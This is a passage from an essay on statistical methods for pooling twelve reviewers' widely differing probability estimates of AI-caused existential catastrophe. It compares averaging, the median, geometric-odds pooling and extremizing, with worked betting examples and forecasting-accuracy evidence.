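This is about three percentage points higher than the 23.6% from dividing first. To see why, let tᵢ be reviewer i's probability for Timelines and cᵢ the reviewer's probability of catastrophe given Timelines. The stated final is tᵢcᵢ, so dividing the averages gives

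Σ tᵢcᵢ / Σ tᵢ = Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = tᵢ / Σ tⱼ

The result is a weighted average of the same twelve conditional probabilities, with each reviewer's weight proportional to how likely they thought the premise was. Daniel's opinion gained weight in the same way in the racehorse example. *Combining Evidence* (2022) gives a general formula for this reweighting. Soares's weight was originally one twelfth, or 8.3%. Multiplying that by his 85% for the premise and dividing by the group's 62.6% gives the 11.3% in the table.

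Wallace's weight falls to 1.3%, while Soares and Kokotajlo's combined weight rises from 16.7% to 21.6%. Anonymous 2 and Anonymous 1 gain the most weight, and both thought the risk was low, so the overall effect is modest. The correlation between the reviewers' Timelines answers and their conditional risks is only about 0.25.

The order matters because averaging estimates (linear pooling) and then conditioning can give a different result from conditioning first. Pettigrew traces this point to Norman Dalkey in 1975. Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance that a town will build a dam and, if it does, a 50% chance that the dam will leak. Ben gives 10% for each. If they condition on the dam being built and then average, they get a 30% chance of a leak. If they average first, they get 50% for a dam and 23% for a leaking dam, which implies a 46% chance of a leak if the dam is built.

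If Ana and Ben use plain averages both before and after the dam is built, someone can offer them a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. Beforehand, they would pay $46 for a ticket that pays $100 if the dam leaks, with a refund if the town never builds it. They would also pay $8 for a ticket that pays $16 if the town does build it. If the dam is built, they then think a leak is only 30% likely and would sell the first ticket for $30. They lose $16 on that ticket and gain $8 on the other, a net loss of $8. If the town never builds the dam, they get a refund on the first ticket and lose the $8 they paid for the second.

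Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* describes this as a dilemma, since a group seems to have equally good reasons to update in either order. One response is to change the weights as evidence arrives, which would have protected Ana and Ben. Pettigrew's *On the accuracy of group credences* (2016) also defends averaging and proposes how the weights should change with new evidence.

Leitgeb suggests keeping the weights but updating by imaging instead of conditioning. Conditioning discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar ones that remain. Imaging does commute with averaging if everybody moves the probability in the same way. Wallace's 90% for a world without APS systems would then go to similar worlds that have them, and somebody would have to decide how dangerous those worlds are.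 The reviewers disagree about that, so imaging isn't much help here.

The choice between 23.6% and 26.8% depends on why the reviewers were weighted equally. If each weight of one twelfth is the chance that that reviewer has the best overall picture of AI, the weights should change once APS systems arrive. If the weights are equal only to give each reviewer the same say, they can stay equal.

### The other two rules

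| | Original pool | Divide, then pool | Pool, then divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16.8% | 23.6% | 26.8% |
| Median | 2.75% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Geometric odds | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The order matters most for the median. The median final estimate comes from Tarsney, Wallace and Anonymous 1, and the median for Timelines, 70%, comes from other reviewers. Dividing the first by the second combines largely unrelated answers.

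The geometric-odds result is more surprising, because this rule is supposed to commute with conditioning. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), which calls the rule logarithmic pooling, gives this property as a reason to use it. The two figures differ because 1.3% and 68.3% (the pooled probability for Timelines) come from separate calculations. The first divides the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the second into APS systems and no APS systems.

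To update properly, we have to pool all three outcomes together. For the twelve reviewers, this gives 41.6% for no APS systems, 56.7% for APS systems without a catastrophe, and 1.7% for a catastrophe. Ruling out the first leaves

1.7% / (1.7% + 56.7%) = 2.8%

which is the same as dividing first. The price is that the pooled probability of catastrophe before the update is now 1.7% instead of 1.3%, because the geometric-odds pool depends on how we divide up the outcomes.

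*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)*, which discusses combining experts' estimates in a different field, reports that no formula avoids both problems. It also mentions some statisticians' reply that a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That reply is fair if the pool is only a summary, but less convincing if somebody intends to keep updating the pool as new information comes in.

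### What the division leaves out

The reviewers answered a question about APS systems arriving at any time before 2070. Arrival in the late 2020s is a special case because it leaves over forty years in which something could go wrong. Suppose APS systems bring a 1% chance of catastrophe each year once people can build them. The risk by 2070 would be 18% if they arrive in 2050 and 35% if they arrive in 2027.

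Early arrival also leaves less time to prepare. Carlsmith expected fully aligned systems to be very difficult to build, but added that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Kokotajlo has reportedly said on a podcast that he would worry much less about superintelligence developed after 2030 than before. Both considerations suggest that simple division gives too low a figure.

The estimates also depend on how APS systems are built. Wallace suspected that people would learn to build them only once they understood AI goals and motivations, and he doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. His 30% for Alignment Difficulty fits that expectation. If APS systems instead come from training on enormous amounts of data, he might think alignment harder, and his 20% would be too low. Thorstad could conclude the opposite, since he regards language models'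 grasp of morality as a reason for optimism.

Using the reviewers' stated final estimates causes two smaller problems. If a reviewer included catastrophes from systems that don't meet the APS definition, dividing the whole estimate by the Timelines probability exaggerates how much it rises. If half a percentage point of Wallace's 2% came from such systems, his conditional figure would be 15%. Kokotajlo's final estimate is also well above the product of his premise probabilities, and using the product instead lowers the arithmetic pool from 23.6% to 21.3% and the geometric-odds pool from 2.8% to 2.5%.

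Anonymous 2's Timelines answer might also have been "above .99%". Reading it as 0.99% raises the geometric-odds pool to 4.1% and the pool-first arithmetic figure to 30.8%.

Finally, the reviewers gave their answers between 2021 and 2023. They have since also seen evidence on the other premises, and dividing by Timelines does not update their answers on those premises.

### What the reviewers have said since

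Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts most openly. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was already 2030 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Kokotajlo moved his again, to November 2027.

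They have sometimes moved in that direction despite having been wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November, however, they thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario.

The November update bears on Carlsmith's third premise, though it gives no new probability of existential catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers, and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a far higher standard than the APS definition sets.

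Aschenbrenner seems to have changed his mind even more. He gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070 in his review, but by June 2024 he was arguing publicly that AGI by 2027 was plausible. If only his Timelines answer changed, his overall estimate would rise from 0.5% to at most 2%.

Carlsmith does not appear to have published a newer figure than his "above 10%". If his answer for Timelines is still 65%, treating that premise as certain would raise his estimate to more than 15%. Nanda and Garfinkel do not appear to have published new answers to the six questions.

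Other people have changed their views too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on drafts of Carlsmith's report, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. The same round-up has a section on the many sceptics.

Updating the pool with only these newer views would be a mistake. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI for a living and were already among the three most worried reviewers. Replacing their answers while keeping the other reviewers' 2021 figures would raise the result partly because of who chose to publish an update.

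## Which pooling rule suits these estimates

Someone who has to act on the twelve reviewers' estimates but can't tell which reviewer understands AI best should average the probabilities, which gives 16.8%. The median, 2.75%, better describes the middle of the panel. The geometric mean of the odds, 1.3%, works best when forecasters have already allowed for their own mistakes, and several of these reviewers had not.

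Statisticians have studied pooling for decades, and Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed the field in 1986. Much of this literature lists the formal properties each rule has or lacks. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, ask instead how the estimates would have to arise for a given rule to be exactly right.

In one of their examples, somebody asks a question about Cambridge without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The answer is 30% for one city and 80% for the other. If both meanings are equally likely, the right probability is the average, 55%. In another example, one model studies an image and another studies the accompanying text. Both start from even odds and report 80%. The right probability is then 94%, because each model has seen evidence that the other has not. So the right way to combine two probabilities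 depends on how their sources relate to each other.

### Betting on the average

A commenter on Bates's essay gave a simple argument for averaging. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances of each, and you win only if both coins land heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. You can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. The average probability is 25%, so the expected gain is

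0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

Pooling 1% and 49% by the geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which implies an expected loss of $11. But anyone who plays this game many times will gain about $5 a round, so the arithmetic mean, 25%, is the right number to bet on.

The reviewers resemble the coin if one of them has roughly the right picture and we don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, describes a similar case where one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the person asking knows nothing else about the subject. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and the geometric-odds rule gives 3.2%.

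The gap is much larger when one expert gives a tiny probability. In an online debate about which rule should be the default, a critic of the geometric-odds pool compared a guaranteed gain of 10 with a gamble on a prize of 500 that might not exist. One expert gives the prize a 10% chance of existing and another gives it 0.1%. Under averaging, the gamble is worth about 25, so we should take it. Under the geometric-odds pool, it is worth about 5, so we should refuse. If the second expert had said one in a billion, we should refuse under the geometric-odds pool even if the prize were 500,000, although one of our two experts thinks we have a 10% chance of winning it.

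Soares and Thorstad are a real example of such a pair. The average of their final estimates is 38.5%, while their geometric-odds pool is 0.08%. Someone who trusted them equally but acted on 0.08% would almost ignore Soares.

This argument depends on the stakes rising in proportion to the probability. The same critic gave an example where they don't, in which two experts put an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%. Those estimates imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years, but the average annual risk of 5.05% implies a lifetime of only about 20 years. It is safer to average the consequences than to average the probabilities and then work out the consequences. For a single event by 2070, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so both methods give the same result.

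Averaging also has a guarantee that concerns the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome o counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If p̄ is the average of the forecasts, then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − variance of the forecasts

The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, because the variance of their forecasts cannot be negative. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that this argument doesn't extend to the average of the log odds.

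| Brier score | If there is no catastrophe | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' average score | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic pool, 16.8% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Median pool, 2.75% | 0.0008 | 0.95 |
| Geometric-odds pool, 1.3% | 0.0002 | 0.97 |

The arithmetic pool beats the reviewers' average score whether or not the catastrophe happens. The other two pools score much worse than that average if it happens and much better if it doesn't. This doesn't show that the arithmetic pool's estimate of 16.8% is right, because never doing worse than the average forecaster is a modest standard. The arithmetic pool has a better expected score than the geometric-odds pool only if the true risk is above 9%, which is halfway between their estimates.

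The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Tammet and colleagues explain it through repeated betting, where losing one bit means ending up with half the money of somebody who knew the true probability. A bettor who uses 1.3% when the true probability is 16.8% loses an average of 0.42 bits per bet, compared with 0.20 bits for one who uses 16.8% when the true probability is 1.3%. Understating the risk by this factor therefore loses about twice as many bits as overstating it.

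### The case for log odds

With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite always sum to 100%. For the reviewers' estimates, they are 1.3% for catastrophe and 98.7% for no catastrophe. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities lacks this symmetry. The average and the median both have it, so symmetry is no reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to either of them.

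External Bayesianity is a better argument. It means that a group gets the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before pooling or after. Suppose everyone agrees that the evidence multiplies the odds by K. Then

each person's odds: oᵢ → K × oᵢ

pooled odds: (Ko₁ × … × Koₙ)^(1/n) = K × (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

If two people start at 1% and 50% and then see evidence that multiplies the odds by four, pooling by the geometric mean of their odds gives 28.7% whether they pool before or after updating. Averaging their probabilities gives 57.8% if they pool first and 41.9% if they update first. Genest proved in 1984 that, within a broad class of rules, only weighted geometric pools give the same result in either order.

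For a single yes-or-no question, however, the median nearly has this property too, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number doesn't change who is in the middle. With twelve reviewers, the median would have it exactly if we took the geometric mean of the two middle reviewers' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. This gives 2.65% instead of 2.75%.

External Bayesianity also requires the reviewers to agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose they learned that the first four premises had come true, including the trillion-dollar failures. By their own answers, Kokotajlo's odds of catastrophe would rise by a factor of 17, Anonymous 1's by a factor of 73, and Thorstad's by a factor of about 22,000. And if some reviewers had predicted the failures much better than others, we should give their estimates more weight. But changing the weights in response to events breaks external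 Bayesianity, even for a geometric pool.

A defender of log odds in the same debate argued that averaging wastes what well-informed people know. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. If the insider's estimate were 0.01% instead, the average would stay at about 5%, but the geometric-odds pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%, reflecting the insider's greater confidence.

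Thorstad is not an insider in this sense. He read the same report as everyone else, and his published reasons are arguments anyone can examine. The critic of log odds replied that scientific experts often build a model and state the probability it gives, such as 10⁻¹², without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. That explanation seems to fit Thorstad's estimate better, since even a very small chance that Carlsmith is roughly right would be enough to raise the estimate.

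The defender of log odds later accepted averaging for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but still recommended log odds for what he called all-considered views, in which people have already weighed everything they know, including other people's opinions. The reviewers' final estimates include both kinds. Kokotajlo took other people's pessimism into account. Garfinkel's 0.4% came from a model he partly distrusted, and the result surprised him.

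In a 2016 survey, Dietrich and List gave another reason to prefer geometric pooling. They recommended it for people who share the same information, and defended averaging as a fair procedure but not as a way to get accurate probabilities. Tammet and colleagues likewise found that the geometric pool is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. But in their simulation both sources give the same number, so every kind of average gives that number. The reviewers read the same report and still disagreed by a factor of millions, so sharing evidence isn't enough to determine how to combine their answers. If they disagree because they hold different views of how AI will develop, their case is closer to the Cambridge one, and averaging is the better rule.

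### What the median ignores

The median depends only on which side of the middle each answer falls. For the twelve reviewers, any answer below 2% has the same effect, so we don't have to decide whether Thorstad meant one in five million or one in a thousand. We can also use answers such as "above 77%" and "below 0.001%" without assigning them exact values. The choice between probabilities and log odds makes almost no difference, because both scales put the reviewers in the same order.

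The median can also be read as the price of a bet. If a ticket cost $2.75 and paid $100 in the event of catastrophe, six of the twelve reviewers would think it underpriced and the other six overpriced.

But the median's resistance to extreme answers is also a drawback. Suppose the five most worried reviewers became certain that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and the other seven didn't change their minds. The median would still be 2.75%, even though the group would now have different reasons to act. The average would rise to 42%.

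For this reason the median is better for summarizing opinion than for making a decision. It also makes sense if we think the extreme answers are mostly errors. That is plausible for a few of the superforecasters, who may have misread the final question, but less so for Soares and Kokotajlo, who explained their high estimates at length.

### How the rules have done on resolved questions

The evidence from human forecasters mostly favours averaging log odds over averaging probabilities. Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities or taking the median. It also did best of the three in an analysis of 899 resolved questions on Metaculus. In 1978, David Seaver had groups of four people answer trivia questions and found little difference between averaging log odds and averaging probabilities,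 but the participants' probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%.

The results differ for forecasts by language models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about events on a prediction market and tested the pooled answers on 94 questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. Averaging did best of the simple rules. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that makes ten forecasts per question, and the choice of pooling rule made little difference to its accuracy. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

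| Test | Average | Median | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 899 questions, newer forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Douven, the ten larger models, 94 questions | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ten forecasts per question | 0.1140 | 0.1138 | not given |

Douven's models did so badly that answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than any of the simple pools. When forecasters are overconfident, a rule that keeps the answer closer to 50% will look good, and averaging usually does this. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident for some years, according to one person who analysed the data, so a rule that gave bolder answers looked good there. The rankings may therefore depend more on the forecasters' habits than on the rules.

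Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 1,121 pairs of language models on questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. They checked how often a pair equalled or beat a stronger model outside the pair. With averaging, 6.2% of pairs did so, compared with 4.6% when pooling by log odds. When a pair only had to score within 5% of the stronger model's score, log odds did slightly better, at 33.5% against 30.8%.

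How the forecasts were weighted made more difference than the pooling rule. When Peng and colleagues used past questions to learn how much weight to give each model, weighted sums of probabilities equalled or beat the stronger model for 28.1% of pairs. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that, in forecasting tournaments, ranking forecasters was more useful for choosing whose answers to pool than ranking individual forecasts. On Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the average's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, whereas switching from averaging to log odds would have lowered it only to 0.130.

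Nobody can learn such weights for Carlsmith's reviewers, because they have no shared record on similar questions. The nearest thing to one is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gives little reason to favour one kind of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, all of them short-term. The institute's fuller report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and domain experts did equally well overall.

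None of these comparisons is a good test of pooling near zero. The Metaculus analysis covered forecasts from 1% to 99%, but four of the twelve reviewers gave less than 1%. Nearly half of Douven's 94 events happened. Peng and colleagues divide their results by subject, not by how unlikely the events were. If any forecast is exactly zero, they return zero under every rule unless another forecaster said 100%. Applied to the superforecasters, this convention would make even the average zero because of Expert 2's 0.0%, despite the other 17 answers.

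The choice of rule also matters less in ordinary forecasting. In simulations by the defender of log odds, averaging and log odds typically gave results within three percentage points of each other when the individual probabilities mostly lay between 10% and 90%, but the reviewers' answers are much more spread out.

A useful test wouldn't need many questions. If 30 independent events each had a true probability of 16.8%, we would expect about five to happen, compared with none or one if the probability were 1.3%. It would be hard, though, to find 30 resolved questions on which informed people had disagreed as much as these reviewers did.

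### Extremizing

Satopää and colleagues got their best results by extremizing, which means multiplying the pooled log odds L by a factor d greater than 1:

extremized log odds = d × L

Multiplying the log odds by a factor above 1 moves the pooled probability further from 50%. For the twelve reviewers, a factor of 1.5 takes the log odds from −4.35 to −6.52 and the probability from 1.3% to about 0.15%. Satopää and colleagues estimated that the best factor for their data was between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range would put the reviewers' pooled probability between 0.6% and 0.000004%.

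Forecasters are extremized because each may hold evidence that the others lack. In the example with the image and the text, averaging the log odds of two 80% answers gives 80%, and doubling the average log odds gives the correct 94%. The gap can be larger. Suppose three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. Players A and B each look at their own card and give player C a 50% chance of winning. Neither A nor B can have the king, so C is certain to win, even though any ordinary average of their estimates is 50%.

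Carlsmith's reviewers shared much of their evidence, unlike players with hidden cards. They read the same argument, and they could all see his estimate of 5%. Some had specialist knowledge, such as Nanda's of neural networks, but most of their written comments offer different judgements of the same considerations. Tammet and colleagues find that the right factor is 1 when evidence is entirely shared. In their example with half-shared evidence, the best factor is 1.2, but some error remains because the right adjustment varies from case to case. A factor of 1.2 would lower the reviewers' pooled estimate to 0.5%.

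The tournament provides some evidence that disagreement over AI doesn't come from hidden information. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If each side had held important facts that the other lacked, sharing them should have brought the two closer. This is a reason not to extremize, though not a conclusive one, given the complaint that there was little real argument.

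There is also a problem with the starting point. Multiplying log odds moves the answer away from 50%, which makes sense if everyone would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. Hardly anyone starts there for an existential catastrophe. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) move the answer away from a baseline instead:

L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

where L₀ is the log odds of the baseline. With many forecasters, their recommended factor approaches 1.73. With a baseline of 50%, that would take the reviewers from 1.3% to 0.05%, and with a baseline of 5% it would take them to 0.5%. But with a baseline of 1%, extremizing would *raise* the pool to 1.5%, because the reviewers are slightly more worried than the baseline.

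Neyman and Roughgarden chose their factor to do as well as possible in the worst case, assuming that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. They derived it for estimates of quantities, but the defender of log odds applied it to probabilities. It did well on the Metaculus questions, particularly with a baseline of 36%, the share that had resolved "yes". Neyman warned that it is unclear what the baseline means when pooling opinions, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. No such data exist for forecasts of human disempowerment.

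### Different rules for other people and for oneself

The commenter who described the two coins still suggested using log odds to pool other people's forecasts, and then averaging arithmetically over your own remaining uncertainty. He treats other people's forecasts as evidence, whereas your own uncertainty covers several possibilities of which only one is true. On this view, you should use the pooled forecast as a central guess, consider how far off it could be, and bet on the average probability across those possibilities.

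Suppose someone starts from the reviewers' 1.3% and thinks the right odds are equally likely to be ten times lower, about the same, or ten times higher. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 0.13%, 1.3% and 11.4%, which average 4.3%. If the factor is a hundred instead of ten, the average is 19%.

So the answer depends mostly on how unsure the person is. Being unsure of the odds by a factor of about a hundred in either direction is not excessive, because that is one standard deviation of the reviewers' own estimates (4.6 in log odds). Someone whose uncertainty is as wide as the reviewers' disagreement ends up close to the arithmetic pool. To stay near 1.3%, they would have to think that taking the geometric mean of the odds had resolved most of that disagreement, and the reviewers wrote nothing to suggest that it had.

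The proposal is still an improvement on using 1.3% directly, because it makes people state how much they trust the pool. It also explains why the two camps in this debate often misunderstand each other, since one is asking how to summarise forecasts and the other is asking what odds to accept.

### Reasons not to pool at all

Every pooled estimate depends on which reviewers were asked. The next table shows the estimates after two imaginary reviewers, who agree exactly with either Soares or Thorstad, are added to the panel of twelve.

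| Two extra reviewers | Arithmetic | Median | Geometric odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Agree with Soares | 25.4% | 6.25% | 2.8% |
| Agree with Thorstad | 14.4% | 2% | 0.3% |

Open Philanthropy could easily have found two more researchers as worried as Soares, or two more philosophers as sceptical as Thorstad. Either choice would have moved the pooled estimate without teaching anyone anything new about AI. More answers would bring the pool closer to the opinion of experts in general if the reviewers were a random sample of experts, but these twelve are not a random sample of any group.

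Their shared reading is a separate difficulty. Pooling improves accuracy because people's mistakes partly cancel out, and mistakes that everybody makes do not cancel. If the errors of n people all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With twelve people and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but all twelve worked through the same six premises, so any bias in that format probably affected most of them. Douven found that a learned pool gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly favoured the more accurate ones. A reviewer who had never seen Carlsmith's premises might therefore add more than another careful reader of the report.

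The reviewers may also have understood some questions differently, for example in what they counted as "much harder". Carlsmith had a particular meaning in mind, so if a reviewer misunderstood a question, the remedy is to ask again rather than average in the mistaken answer. Averaging is right in the Cambridge example because nobody knows which city the question is about.

*AIA Forecaster* provides some evidence for looking into disagreements before pooling. It uses a "supervisor", an AI agent that examines why the separate forecasts differ and tries to resolve the conflict, and this substantially improved on simple averaging. For Carlsmith's reviewers, the equivalent would be to ask Garfinkel and Kokotajlo what evidence about trained systems would change their answers on Alignment Difficulty, and then look for it.

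A funder who refuses to pool the estimates still needs a number, because deciding how much to spend on AI safety means acting as if the risk had some probability. One who reads all twelve reviews and then follows their own judgement is still weighting the reviewers, just without writing the weights down. The range of estimates is useful for a different decision, how much to spend on finding out more. If all twelve reviewers had said 3%, another review would probably change little. Their estimates range from one in five million to above 77%, so resolving even one disagreement could be very useful.
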